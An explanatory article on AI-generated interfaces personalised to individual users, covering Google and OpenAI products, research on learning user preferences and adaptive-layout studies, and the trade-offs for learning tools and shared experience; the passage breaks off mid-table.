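# Interfaces generated for one person: learned preferences, the work of learning tools, and the loss of shared experience

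## What are personalised generated interfaces?

A personalised generated interface is a screen that an AI model builds when someone makes a request, and fits to what the system has learned about that person. An interface is everything a person sees and operates to use a computer system, including the text, pictures, buttons and menus, and the order in which they appear. For most of the history of computing, designers made the interface once and everyone who used the program got roughly the same one. Since November 2025, Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have released products in which a model generates part of the interface for each request. Both companies also invite users to connect their email and other personal records, which would let a model tailor the interface to each person.

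Suppose two people type the same request into such a product, asking it to plan four days in Lisbon in April. The first has let the system read her email, which contains a hotel booking, and has often asked about step-free routes in earlier conversations. She gets a map centred on the hotel, with walks that avoid stairs and a button for moving an outing to a drier day. The second hasn't connected any accounts, but he has a long history of questions about cheap travel and live music. He gets a table of hostels, a slider for his daily budget and a list of concerts. Neither of them chose a layout, and neither can see what the other got. To plan a trip together, they would first have to compare screens. The example is invented, but Google and OpenAI between them already offer generated tools, memory of earlier conversations and access to a user's email.

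### Fixed, adaptable, adaptive and generative interfaces

Designers build a fixed interface in advance, and it looks and works the same for everybody. Users change an adaptable interface deliberately, for example by moving a toolbar or choosing larger text. An adaptive interface changes automatically, for example by moving the commands someone uses most to the top of a menu. A generative interface is one that an AI model creates on demand. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025), where "UI" is short for user interface, announced Google's version. The paper describes a model that "generates not only content but an entire user experience", and contrasts it with the static, predefined interfaces in which AI models usually deliver their answers.

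"Adaptable" and "adaptive" describe who changes an interface, while "generative" describes what made it. A generative interface can therefore also be adaptable or adaptive, and in practice it tends to be some of each. ChatGPT's generated displays, which OpenAI calls Intelligent UI, are an example. Wheatley (2026), in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*, reports that the model determines when an answer calls for charts or buttons, and that users can also ask for a more interactive version at any time. Who makes the change affects how much control users have, since a person who asked for a change at least knows that it happened.

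*Simulating a neural operating system with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* (Shin, Eslami and Sewak, 2025) describes a Google prototype that imitates a computer's operating system. After every click, a language model (a model that produces text, including code) writes the code for a new screen. Opening the same folder twice could show entirely different contents. People expect a folder's contents to stay the same, so the researchers added an optional store of screens already generated, which the system reuses for the rest of the session. A generative interface can therefore show two people different things without using any information about either of them, because the model's output varies between runs.

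### Fitting the request and fitting the person

A generated screen can fit the request or the person making it, but AI is often called "personalised" or "tailored" without distinguishing the two. A rough test is to have two people type the same words. If their screens differ more than one person's would on asking twice, the system is using something about the people themselves; otherwise, the interface fits only the request.

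Going by the companies' own descriptions, most of what they have launched so far tailors interfaces to the request. Leviathan and colleagues write that Google's tools in Search answer "a user's question", and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe Intelligent UI as combining text, visuals and interactive elements "to fit your question". Most of the examples that sound personal are also tailored to the request. Leviathan and colleagues point out that explaining the microbiome (the microbes that live in and on the body) to a five-year-old takes different content and features from explaining it to an adult, but presumably the request mentions the five-year-old, so anybody who typed the same sentence would get the child's version.

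To fit an interface to a person, a system needs information that the request does not contain, and the obvious source is memory of past use. In the prototype that Shin and colleagues built, the model can take the user's last several actions into account, so a calculator might show different things to someone who has just come from a shopping cart and someone who has just come from a travel booking. Such a short memory captures what a person is doing more than who they are. ChatGPT keeps a longer memory for each account, and Google's Personal Intelligence feature lets Search draw on a user's Gmail and Google Photos if the user connects them. In *A new era for AI Search*, a post from May 2026, Google extended Personal Intelligence to nearly 200 countries and territories with no subscription, and promised generated interfaces to all Search users. Google presented these as separate features and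 did not describe a screen whose layout depends on someone's email, but both belong to the same product, and combining them looks like a short step.

The companies have said they want to move in this direction. After the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the next model should remember users' preferences, habits, ideologies and even tone of voice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6*. Remembering ideologies would go well beyond adjusting display settings such as font size. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI was aiming for a single interface that grows "more personalized to a user over time". These are statements of intent, and such plans tend to slip.

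To act on such a memory, a system must work out what to show. It usually does this with a preference model, a learned function that predicts which of several options a particular person will prefer. Given the Lisbon request, the model would rank the map with step-free walks above the table of hostels for the first traveller, and the table above the map for the second.

### Four levels of personalisation

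When two people see different screens, how much it matters depends on what differs. The two travellers illustrate four levels of difference.

| Level | What varies between people | In the Lisbon case |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | How things look | She gets large type on a pale map; he gets a dense table on a dark background |
| Function | Which controls exist | She has a button for avoiding stairs; he has a budget slider |
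| Content | What the system states or shows | She reads that a hilltop district is exhausting and best avoided; he reads that it is the best part of the city |
| Messages | How the system rewrites other people's words | The hotel's long email about building work reaches her as a warning and him as "some noise in the mornings" |

Presentation is the easiest level to hold constant. Leviathan and colleagues say a product can keep every generated result in one style for all users, and they show pages on different subjects in the same green style. As an example of personalised function, Shin and colleagues sketch a calendar that would respond to a moved appointment by replacing the standard dialog box with buttons for the best alternative times, based on the attendees' schedules. Personalised content is already on sale. OpenAI offers explanations of a user's health records and financial answers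 based on the accounts the user has connected.

A mild form of personalisation at the level of messages has also arrived. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a plugin, still in testing and open to some paying customers, that takes notes on a meeting and saves what the company calls "personalized summaries" with a to-do list. The audio is deleted once the notes are ready. If several people in a meeting each use the plugin, each may leave with a different written version of what their colleagues said, and none of them can check it against the plugin's recording.

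The worry about shared experience grows as one moves down the table. A shared experience is one that several people have had of the same thing and can refer to together. It adds to their common ground, which is what people in a conversation assume they all know and so don't need to say. A different colour scheme barely reduces common ground. Someone helping a friend by phone can no longer say "press the green button", but can say "press the one marked Book" instead. Different controls reduce it more, because the helper may be describing a button that the friend does not have. When the content differs, two people can talk for some time about what they assume is the same event, or the same hilltop district, before they notice that they have read incompatible accounts of it. They then have to work out what happened before they can discuss what to make of it.

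Message rewriting is the only level at which the sender and recipient see different versions of the same message. Two travellers may read different guides, but each sees the same text as the guide's source. When a system rewrites the hotel's email, the hotel has no way of knowing what its guest read.

This ordering has exceptions. A summary of one person's bank account doesn't reduce common ground, since nobody else expected to see it. Common ground is usually lost when people believe they have seen the same thing and don't know that their versions differed. The levels also overlap. Showing one hotel in large type at the top of a screen and nine others in small type below changes only the presentation, strictly speaking, but many people will read about only one hotel. Removing the control that lists the other nine would change the function, with much the same result.

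### What is in use

Google moved first, with two releases on 18 November 2025. It added two experiments, dynamic view and visual layout, to its Gemini chatbot app, and warned that users might at first see only one of them. In dynamic view, the model designs and codes an interactive page for each prompt (the user's typed request). One of Google's demonstrations was a Van Gogh gallery that described the painter's life at the time of each work. The other release was in AI Mode, the part of Google Search where a model answers questions in conversation. There the model could build simulations and tools, such as one showing how the enzyme RNA polymerase copies genes and how the process differs between bacteria and more complex cells. At first, only subscribers to Google's paid AI Pro and Ultra plans in the United States had access, and a result could take a minute or more to appear.

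Within a year the audience was far larger. AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users by May 2026, when Google promised free generated interfaces to everyone in Search that summer. It also announced small custom applications that users could return to, such as a fitness tracker that draws on reviews, maps and the local weather. American subscribers were to get these first, in the following months. Unlike the earlier tools, these applications last, so a person who uses the same generated tracker for weeks may be using an interface that nobody else has.

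By 21 August, AI Mode was no longer the only part of Google Search that could build interactive tools. Southern (2026), in *Google's Generated Interfaces Could Compete With Tool Pages*, reported that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on ordinary results pages, could build them too. On 12 November, Google began putting a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, into Search worldwide, as Stein (2026) announced for the company in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*. According to Sood (2026), in *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers*, users can expect more images, comparison tables and interactive tools in every language that AI Mode supports.

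OpenAI launched Intelligent UI in ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, along with its GPT-6 models. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers worldwide got it first, though Enterprise administrators can affect whether their staff have it. The rollout to the Free and Go plans began the next day. OpenAI says it produces side-by-side comparisons, diagrams, calculators, bill splitters and games, among other things, and still uses plain text when that works best. Wheatley reports that at the press briefing the company showed a breakdown of a seven-speed bicycle with a button for learning about each part, and a plan for a lamb roast whose recipe recalculated the ingredients when the user changed the number of guests. Aarush Selvan, a product manager at OpenAI, named trip planning as another everyday task for which "the most helpful answers aren't just text".

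The model that generates the screens also depends on the user's plan. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise use GPT-6 Sol, while Free and Go use GPT-6 Luna. Two friends who ask ChatGPT the same question may therefore see different screens because of their plans, rather than because of anything the system has learned about their tastes.

### The promise and the worries

Supporters expect people will no longer have to learn tools, because the tools will adapt to them. Leviathan and colleagues look forward to users getting an interface suited to their needs without choosing from a catalogue of applications.

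Critics fear that people will become isolated as more of what they see becomes private media, which a system generates for one person and nobody else sees. People may then lose the common experience on which conversation and collective decisions depend. Critics also fear manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. A system that has learned what someone responds to and controls the whole screen has more ways to steer them. Finally, critics fear dependence, where people can no longer easily do without a system because they have lost the skill, the alternatives have gone, or they have become attached to it.

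## How does a system learn what interface a person wants?

To fit an interface to one person, a system has to generate at least one working screen and then judge whether that person would like it. Developers have made much more progress on generating screens than on judging them for individuals.

### How a model builds a page

Leviathan and colleagues describe Google's method, in which the system answers each request with a complete web page that the user's browser displays unchanged. Along with the request, the model receives a long set of standing instructions. The paper reproduces an example of about 3,000 words from an early prototype. Most of it is technical guidance on formatting code and avoiding mistakes, but it also includes a general policy that the model should build something interactive even when a sentence would do, such as a working clock for a user who asks the time.

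In one example from the instructions, a visitor to Singapore names a hotel and asks for a sightseeing jog of up to 10 kilometres. The model first decides what kind of application would help, in this case a map. It must then search the web for the hotel's coordinates and nearby sights, because the instructions forbid relying on memory alone for facts about real places. Next it lists about a dozen possible features and discards the weak ones. Finally it codes a page that draws one to three routes, marks the sights and lets the user switch between routes.

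A server supplies the model with tools, including web search, image search and image generation. The model writes a short description into the code wherever a picture should go, so it doesn't have to wait for the picture itself. When the page opens, the browser sends the description to the server, which finds or generates the image.

Before the user sees the page, a series of small programs repairs it. They insert the access keys that services such as Google Maps require, correct common coding errors and deal with nonexistent icons that the model has referred to. Another program adds code that reports any error in the user's browser. The amount of repair needed depends heavily on the model. On one set of prompts, 60% of the pages from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, an older and smaller Google model, contained errors, while the researchers found no errors in pages from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3.

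The prototype's instructions include nothing about the user apart from the conversation and, if the user shares it, an estimated location. Two people in the same city who typed the same first request would give the model the same information.

### Free-form code and ready-made parts

A model that writes all the code itself can make almost anything, including games and simulations, but its code may fail or do harm when it runs on the user's device. Alternatively, the model can assemble screens from a fixed library of components, such as buttons, charts and forms, that programmers have already built and tested. Leviathan and colleagues call an earlier version of this approach "Templated UI" and present their own system as a break from it. OpenAI chose components for ChatGPT's Intelligent UI, which, according to Wheatley, draws on a library that the GPT-6 models learned during training.

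Google is also developing a component system alongside its free-form one. *Introducing A2UI* (2025) describes an open format that lets an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for a user) send an interface to an application run by someone else. To book a restaurant table, the agent might send a list containing a date picker, a time selector and a submit button. The agent can request only components from the application's approved catalogue, and the application draws them in its own style. Because the agent sends a description rather than program code, a faulty or hostile agent has less opportunity to do damage. The same description can also produce a native-looking interface on both a phone and a website.

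The catalogue can be quite small. The standard one in a Google tutorial, *Frontend Experiences with ADK and A2UI*, has 18 basic components, though developers can add their own, such as an interactive map. In April 2026, Google's *A2UI v0.9* promoted the format as a way for agents to build interfaces from a company's existing components. A2UI's developers still describe it as an early-stage preview.

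Components also limit how much two people's screens can differ. An agent using A2UI can vary which controls appear and their text, but the application decides how they look, and a date picker works the same way each time. Someone helping a friend by phone would at least recognise the parts. However, components also narrow the range of possible tools. Before making the apps described in *I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI*, Pathak (2026) had used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to make a budgeting tool and dashboards for a share portfolio. Pathak liked how visual and interactive these were but called them "big, clunky HTML pages". ChatGPT's mini-apps were quicker, but Pathak judged that they were not ready for general use.

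### Do people prefer generated pages?

Leviathan and colleagues tested whether people like free-form generated pages, using about 100 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. Human raters compared pairs of responses to the same prompt. They preferred the generated page to text formatted with headings and lists in 82.8% of comparisons, and preferred the text in 13.9%. The researchers also paid freelance web developers to make a page for each prompt. The generated pages won 35.3% of comparisons against the freelancers' pages and lost 50.0%, and the raters had no preference in the rest. The freelancers typically spent three to five hours on a page and charged $100 to $130 for it, so matching or beating them half the time is a strong result for an automatic system.

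The raters only saw finished pages, however, so their ratings did not reflect waiting time. Generation often took a minute or two, or about half that if users started on a page while the model was still writing it. Few people would wait a minute for an interactive answer to "is 897 prime?", another of Google's test prompts. The system also did not tailor the pages to the raters, so the 82.8% is evidence that people in general like generated pages, but not that they would like pages made for them personally.

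*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with a more elaborate system. Before writing any code, the model plans the interface's views and how each control should respond to a click. It then generates several candidates and scores them out of 100, using criteria it has written for that request. It revises the best candidate and repeats the process until one scores at least 90 or five rounds have passed, which can take several minutes.

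On 100 test queries written by an AI model, human judges preferred the generated interface to a chat answer from Claude 3.7 in 84% of cases, and to one from GPT-4o in 69%. When 76 people each supplied five queries of the kind they usually put to a chatbot, the generated interface won only 50.8% of comparisons and lost 41.1%. The test queries included many structured tasks, such as analysing sales data, for which an interactive display is clearly useful. People's own queries also included personal and emotional matters. The second result is probably the better guide to everyday use.

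The second study also gives some evidence that people differ in whether they want a generated interface at all. About 30% of participants preferred one in at least four of their five comparisons, and 18% preferred chat as strongly. If everyone had the same odds on every query, chance alone would have produced groups of roughly 20% and 10%. So some of the difference between people seems real, and the most useful thing a system could learn about some users is that they would rather have text.

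### Learning one person's taste

Ordinary software has a settings menu, but nobody can choose settings in advance for screens that do not exist yet. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, tried to learn a person's preferences from a few choices instead. To measure how much people disagree, they first had AI models generate four versions of each of 100 phone screens. Then 20 people with some knowledge of design judged all 600 pairs of versions of the same screen.

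On average, two participants chose the same screen 62.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. They agreed most about forms, at 72%, and much less about screens such as media players and logins, at 54% to 57%.

The researchers then asked 13 participants to explain their choices on the pairs that had split the group almost evenly. Some cared about the same feature but wanted opposite things, such as a light or a dark background. Others wanted similar things but ranked them differently. For example, two people who both liked pictures could disagree because one put readability first and the other visual polish. These preferences were partly stable. When the researchers randomly divided the screens into two halves, the weight a person gave to readability over polish was similar in both (a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match). Preferences for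 colour theme were less consistent, with a correlation of 0.53.

Eight choices are far too few to build a model of someone's taste from nothing, so Peng and colleagues borrow from earlier users. They treat a new user as a weighted mixture of people whose choices they already have. All the earlier users start with equal weight, and after each choice the system updates the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

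$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i\, q_i}{\sum_j w_j\, q_j}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on earlier user $i$ before the newcomer's latest choice, and $q_i$ is the probability that user $i$ would have made the same choice between the same two screens. The denominator sums over all earlier users, which keeps the weights adding up to 1.

Suppose there are only two earlier users, Ana and Ben, each with a weight of 0.5. A new user prefers a map to a table. Ana would have chosen the map with probability 0.8 and Ben with probability 0.3. Multiplying each person's weight by their probability gives 0.40 for Ana and 0.15 for Ben, and dividing by the sum, 0.55, gives new weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If Ana would make the new user's next choice with probability 0.4 and Ben with probability 0.9, the weights move back to about 0.54 and 0.46. The weights can settle on a blend, so the new user does not have to resemble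 any one earlier user.

The system also chooses each question to reduce its uncertainty about whom the new user resembles. It measures this uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the weight is spread evenly across people and zero when it all rests on one person. For every pair it could show, it calculates the probability of each answer, the weights that would result, and the average entropy that would remain. It then shows the pair with the largest expected drop in entropy.

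With Ana and Ben at equal weights, the entropy is 1 bit. If both would choose the same screen from a pair with probability 0.8, asking about that pair removes no entropy, because neither answer would change the weights. The question about the map and the table removes 0.19 bits on average. A pair on which Ana would choose the first screen with probability 0.9 and Ben with probability 0.1 removes 0.53 bits on average, so the system would ask about that one. The real system has more earlier users and four answers, because people say whether they like a screen "better" or "much better". In a later trial with 12 new users, no two people got the same series of questions.

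To judge which of two new screens a user would prefer, the system looks up the 100 pairs in its records that most resemble them. It adds up earlier users' verdicts on those pairs, giving more weight to close visual matches and to people who resemble the new user, and picks the screen that the total favours. To personalise a request, an AI model generates 16 candidate screens and the preference model chooses among them. Supple, an older system, instead fitted the layout to the user while generating it.

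### How much of taste is shared?

Peng and colleagues tested their system by treating each of the 20 participants in turn as a newcomer. It predicted 61.12% of the newcomer's choices correctly before that person had answered anything, and 62.05% after eight answers. Guessing would score 50%, so more than nine-tenths of the system's advantage over guessing came from data on the other participants' preferences.

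Even 62.05% is a low score. A randomly chosen participant's choices would have predicted another's about as often, although the system had the harder task of judging screens that no earlier user had rated. People may share some taste and otherwise choose rather haphazardly, in which case there is little more to learn, or they may have settled individual tastes that eight questions are too few to uncover. The stable leanings on readability and polish support the second explanation, but the first has some support too, since a few participants changed their preference when they saw the same or a similar pair again.

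The trial with 12 new users gave a more encouraging result. Each person wrote a short description of the interfaces they liked and answered eight questions. They then compared screens for 20 new requests, without knowing which method had produced each screen.

| What the system used | How it arrived at a screen | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The request only | Generated one screen | 41.25% |
| The request and a written profile | Generated one screen | 47.5% |
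| The request and a written profile | A general AI model picked from 16 screens | 50.9% |
| The request, a written profile and eight choices | The preference model picked from the same 16 screens | 60.35% |

The answers barely improved the predictions, yet they led to screens that people clearly preferred. This may be partly because a small gain in accuracy on each comparison matters more when a system chooses the best of 16 screens. Peng and colleagues caution that accuracy on pairs is an imperfect guide to the quality of the final choice.

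The trial did not include screens picked by the same preference model before it had any answers from the user. Such a model would pick what earlier participants tended to like, and it might have done nearly as well. In the earlier test, the system was right 61.12% of the time with no answers, while GPT-5.2, a general AI model, was right 56.78% of the time after seeing all eight. The 60.35% win rate is good evidence that a model trained on people's choices of screens picks better than a general AI model working from a written profile, but it is much weaker evidence that personalization produced the wins.

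If most of the gain comes from shared taste, a designer could get much of it by giving everyone the same well-chosen screen, which would also preserve a common interface. That conclusion holds only for layout and appearance. The participants compared single screens and had no real task to complete, and all 20 of the original group knew something about design. People also differ in what they need, regardless of taste. For example, a traveller who cannot climb stairs needs a different map from one who can.

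### Choices, descriptions, memory and behaviour

People who choose between finished screens don't have to put their preferences into words. Peng and colleagues estimate that eight such choices take two or three minutes. But a person who notices the colours in one comparison may notice the buttons in the next, and the system counts a hesitant choice as heavily as a confident one. The answers may also go out of date when a company replaces the model that generates the screens, because the new model's designs can involve different trade-offs.

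A written profile is easier for the user to read and correct. In the trial with 12 people, the typical profile was 28 words long and mentioned qualities such as simplicity, spacing and colour. Profiles helped a little, as the table shows, but people's descriptions didn't always match their choices. Some who asked for minimal screens picked denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier. Someone who asks for a "clean and simple" screen hasn't said how much information they would give up to get it.

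People may not form many of their preferences until they have something to react to. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) began by showing ten people some pages that Claude had generated and asking what they would change. The participants suggested 332 changes. They said they would not normally have asked for them because the pages looked finished or because they feared that a request about one part would alter the whole page.

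The researchers then built a prototype called DITTO, which puts questions in the generated interface itself. It might show a rough sketch before the full page, leave a slot empty for the user to fill, or mark a chart with a small symbol that opens alternatives. The designers can vary how finished the page looks, how noticeable the questions are, how many appear at once, how often they return, how much pressure they put on the user to answer, and which part of the page they refer to. Twelve people used DITTO for three tasks each and responded to 139 of the 330 prompts it displayed. In 63% of the cases they rated, they said the preference had come to them when they saw the prompt. One participant said that without the alternatives "I would probably have been satisfied and just used it".

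That comment could mean that the prompts uncovered a need, or that they created dissatisfaction with a page that was good enough. Kim and colleagues did not compare DITTO with a generator that asks nothing, or measure whether the altered pages worked better.

The DITTO study also looked for preferences that a system could carry from one task to the next and found little sign of any. One participant chose a weekly calendar for one page and a list of badges for another. When people faced comparable decisions, they repeated their earlier choice no more often than in a shuffled comparison (0.075 against 0.139), though the whole study yielded only six comparable pairs. This need not contradict the stable leanings that Peng and colleagues found, because someone can consistently value readability and still want a calendar for one task and a list for the next. In DITTO, people's attitudes to being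 asked questions seemed steadier. Those who welcomed questions in their first two sessions tended to welcome them in the third.

Stored memory requires no effort from the user. ChatGPT's record of past conversations, or the email a user connects to Google, can supply facts that no choice between layouts would reveal, such as a hotel booking. But stored memory is a less reliable guide to what someone wants now. Suppose the first traveller to Lisbon had asked about step-free routes for her mother, who isn't coming on this trip. The system would leave out streets she would enjoy, and she would have no reason to suspect it. A question such as "Do you need to avoid stairs?" would take a few seconds to answer and would prevent the error.

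A system can also infer preferences from behaviour, by recording what people click, what they ignore and how long they hesitate. Peng and colleagues suggest that quick decisions probably reflect stronger preferences than slow ones, but they do not know how much a system could learn this way in ordinary use. The DITTO study gives a reason for caution, because participants rated the prompts they had ignored almost exactly as welcome as those they had acted on (3.97 against 3.98 out of 5). Some had looked at the alternatives and decided that the page was fine as it was. A system that learned only from clicks would have treated these prompts as unwanted and stopped offering them.

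Three participants went on to use DITTO for several days. Each person's own history was hardly better than everyone's pooled history at predicting which prompts they would act on, but for two of them it better predicted how they would feel about the prompts. All three broadly recognised themselves in the profiles the researchers had built from their clicks and survey answers. They said they would rather adjust their profile with a few sliders than approve or reject each type of prompt.

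Clicks also depend on which options the system offers. When DITTO's users expressed a preference through a prompt, they selected one of the alternatives DITTO had suggested 79% of the time. The record of their preferences therefore partly reflected the system's own suggestions, and a system that keeps learning from such a record may change the preferences it is supposed to follow.

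## Would people no longer need to learn tools?

Supporters expect generated interfaces not only to please people but also to spare them the work of learning software.

### The argument from learning cost

The argument has four steps:

1. People come to a computer with a goal. A teacher, say, wants to know which families haven't paid for a school trip.
2. A fixed tool accepts only the commands its designers built, so the teacher has to translate the goal into those commands. In a spreadsheet, that might mean filtering a column for blanks and then sorting by class.
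3. The teacher has to learn how to make that translation, and some of what she learns about one program is useless in the next.
4. A system that has her goal in ordinary words, and some information about her, can do the translation itself. It can show a list of the unpaid families with a button for sending reminders.

The second and third steps draw on *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985), which describes two gulfs between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution lies between what someone wants and the actions the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the machine displays and what the person needs to know to judge whether the action worked. In the paper's example of the second gulf, an operator controls how fast a water tank fills. If the gauge shows only the current level, the operator has to watch it for a while and work out the rate.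 A gauge that shows the rate removes that work.

Designers can bridge a gulf by building commands and displays that match the task, or users can bridge it by learning to think in the machine's terms. But the better a set of commands fits one task, the less it can do outside that task. If designers add specialised commands for every purpose, they end up with a huge system that even experts don't fully know. A model that builds a new interface for each request seems to escape this trade-off, because it can make the teacher a narrow, well-fitted interface today and a quite different one tomorrow. That is probably the best theoretical reason to take the promise seriously.

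The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen made the practical case for generated interfaces in *Generative UI from Gemini 3 Pro*, just after Google's launch of November 2025. On an ordinary website, people have to work through menus and irrelevant material to reach the part they need, which Nielsen calls a "navigation tax". A generated page can show just that part. Software used to be expensive, so companies built it to last for years and serve millions. Nielsen expects cheap interfaces that people use once and discard. Nielsen's evidence was Google's preference ratings, which did not measure learning. Nielsen forecast that AI would design better interfaces than people by late 2026, but only for fairly simple problems such as preparing a home for an earthquake. The forecast left out complex software like Excel, which people spend the most time learning.

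### Supple and people with motor impairments

The best evidence that a generated interface can serve someone better than a designer's comes from people whom standard software serves badly. *Automatically Generating Personalized User Interfaces with Supple* (Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock, 2010) describes a system that generates dialog boxes without a language model. Supple starts from a list of the information a program needs, such as a light level between 0 and 10. Each item could become a slider, a list or a drop-down menu, and the controls could share one page or sit behind tabs. There can be as many as 10<sup>17</sup> combinations, and Supple searches for the one it estimates will suit a particular person best. It can skip most of them because it drops a partial layout as soon as no way of completing it could beat the best layout found so far.

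The cost can reflect what a person says they like or what they can physically do. Gajos and colleagues compared the two with 11 people who had motor impairments and 6 who did not. Each participant answered questions about which controls they preferred and took tests of how well they could operate a mouse or similar device. They then used three dialog boxes, two of them copied from Microsoft Word, each in a standard version and two versions that Supple generated for them.

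| Version | Time saved by people with motor impairments | Time saved by the others | Error rate for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | – | 3.96% |
| Fitted to stated preferences | 10% | 4% | 2.57% |
| Fitted to measured ability | 28% | 18% | 0.93% |

The versions fitted to ability narrowed the gap in speed between the two groups by 62%. They also differed a good deal from one another. One participant moved the pointer quickly but inaccurately, and got large targets that required more scrolling. Another was slow but accurate, and got smaller targets all on one page, so no single redesign would have suited both. *Automatically generating user interfaces* (Gajos, Wobbrock and Weld, 2007) reports an earlier pilot in which one woman completed tasks that she could not do at all with the standard interface. The other users ranged from 3% slower to 43% faster.

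These effects are large, but the study did not test whether a fitted interface is easier to learn. To measure physical effort alone, the researchers used an animated border to lead participants to each control in turn, so participants hardly had to search for anything. The ability tests used to fit the interface also took people with motor impairments between 30 and 90 minutes. Most of the benefit came from measuring what people could do. Asking them what they liked produced about a third of the time saving for people with impairments, so systems that learn mainly from people's choices between screens may help them less.

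Supple's dialog boxes also stayed the same for as long as participants used them, so an interface can be personal without continually changing.

### What happens when the layout changes

In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, Findlater and McGrenere (2004) had 27 students make the same 200 menu selections with each of three menu designs. Every menu had a top section with room for four items. In the static design, the researchers had filled it with the items the task would need most often. In the adaptable design, the students filled it themselves. In the adaptive design, the software kept updating it with items the student had used recently or often. After a practice run, the 200 selections took an average of 306.5 seconds with static menus, 318.8 with adaptable ones and 331.6 with adaptive ones.

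The adaptive menus began with the same four items at the top as the static ones, and became about 8% slower only because they changed. Fifteen students named them the most frustrating design, and six complained that they were inconsistent.

The researchers knew in advance which items the students would need and put them in a section at the top of the static menus, an advantage that real menus lack. An ordinary menu without that section was much slower on the first run. Fifteen students liked the adaptable menus best, eight the adaptive ones and four the static ones. So people seem to want menus that fit them, and a well-chosen section at the top works better when its items don't move.

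Other experiments have had mixed results. In slides for *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues (2006) listed seven studies from 1985 to 2005 and marked two as favourable to adaptation, two as unfavourable and three as mixed or unclear. Two years later, some of the same researchers tried to find out why adaptation helps in some cases and not in others. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) added a toolbar with eight changing buttons to a version of Word. When a person needed a button, the toolbar contained it either 50% or 70% of the time. The toolbar's contents either followed a simple rule (the eight most recently used buttons) or changed at random.

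Twenty-three participants finished a set of tasks in 177 seconds on average with the more accurate toolbar, against 197 with the less accurate one. Being able to predict the toolbar's contents made no significant difference to their speed, but it did make them feel more in control (4.73 against 3.73 on a seven-point scale). This counts against the criticism that unpredictable interfaces inevitably slow people down. A toolbar that is accurate enough can be useful even when nobody can tell how the software chose its contents.

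However, the ordinary Word buttons never moved in this experiment, so someone who didn't find a button on the extra toolbar could go to its usual place. When a model generates a whole new page, that place is usually gone too, so a bad guess causes the user more trouble.

### Why a moving layout prevents habits

Hutchins and colleagues quote an experienced user of vi, a text editor known for its cryptic commands. When this person thought of deleting a word, their fingers typed "dw". With enough practice, people remember an action instead of planning it. This works only if the same action has the same result every time.

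Memory for places works similarly. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026) summarises research in which people first remember the general layout of a screen and then use it to find particular items. When the layout changes, that memory no longer helps them find things.

Even occasional changes to an interface can undo a lot of practice. Suppose a button is in its usual place four times out of five. The user can't predict when it will have moved, so she has to look every time, and she is barely faster when it's in its usual place than when it isn't.

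An advocate could answer that habits only compensate for bad design. Hutchins and colleagues partly agree. They point out that practice helps the user cross the gulf without narrowing it, and that a tool can get credit for work its user has done. But the practised user still deletes the word in a fraction of a second and keeps her mind on the sentence. A better-designed interface has to be faster than that without requiring practice.

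### Generated interfaces over repeated use

Recent studies suggest that the same problem affects pages generated by language models. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested Maru, a system that remembers how a person organises information. If someone browsing apartments groups them by neighbourhood, or uses "affordable" to mean under $1,800 a month, Maru stores that as a rule and applies it to the next screen. Twelve people used both Maru and a similar system without stored rules, and said after each new screen whether it suited them.

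Without stored rules, approval fell from 71% in the first half of a session to 33% in the second, compared with a fall from 74% to 61% with them. People using the version without rules got a new interface for every request, and after a few requests they wanted the one they already had. When one participant asked the system to add activities to the calendar it had just made, it produced a new calendar instead. Some people worked around this by pasting their earlier requests back in with one more condition added. Others stopped generating screens and went back to an old one.

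Remembering everything didn't solve the problem either. One participant moved on from comparing living costs to choosing a research laboratory, but kept getting screens organised around housing. The two people with the most stored rules approved of the fewest screens. Stored rules can make an interface steadier for its owner, but they can also make it less like other people's. When six people explored careers or graduate schools without stored rules, all six ended with a table. Another six did so with Maru and ended with four different layouts.

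Generated interfaces look more promising for beginners. *TaskLens* (2025) reports a small experiment with Blender, a 3D-graphics program known for its crowded screen. Beginners used either the standard interface or one that a model had generated around their task. Completion times were similar on the first task, but beginners with the generated interface were significantly faster on the second, more demanding one. They also felt that it helped them understand the concepts. These results fit the argument about the effort of learning tools, since beginners haven't yet made that effort.

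All these studies were short. Even the trial of DITTO, the system that puts questions inside generated pages, followed its three regular users for only three or four days. Habits can take longer than that to form, so the studies may understate the advantage of a fixed layout.

### When learning pays off

Whether learning a tool is worthwhile depends on how often someone will use it. The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a fixed tool takes 60 minutes to learn and then 2 minutes per use. A generated one takes no learning but 5 minutes per use, which includes describing what you want and checking what you get. If $L$ is the learning time, and $f$ and $g$ are the minutes per use of the fixed and generated tools, the total times are equal after

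$$n = \frac{L}{g - f} = \frac{60}{5 - 2} = 20$$

uses. At that point, each has taken 100 minutes. Anyone who will do the task fewer than 20 times saves time with the generated tool, and anyone who will do it more often should learn the fixed one.

Faster generation moves the break-even point, slowly at first and then very quickly:

| Minutes per use of the generated tool | Uses before the fixed tool wins |
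|---|---|
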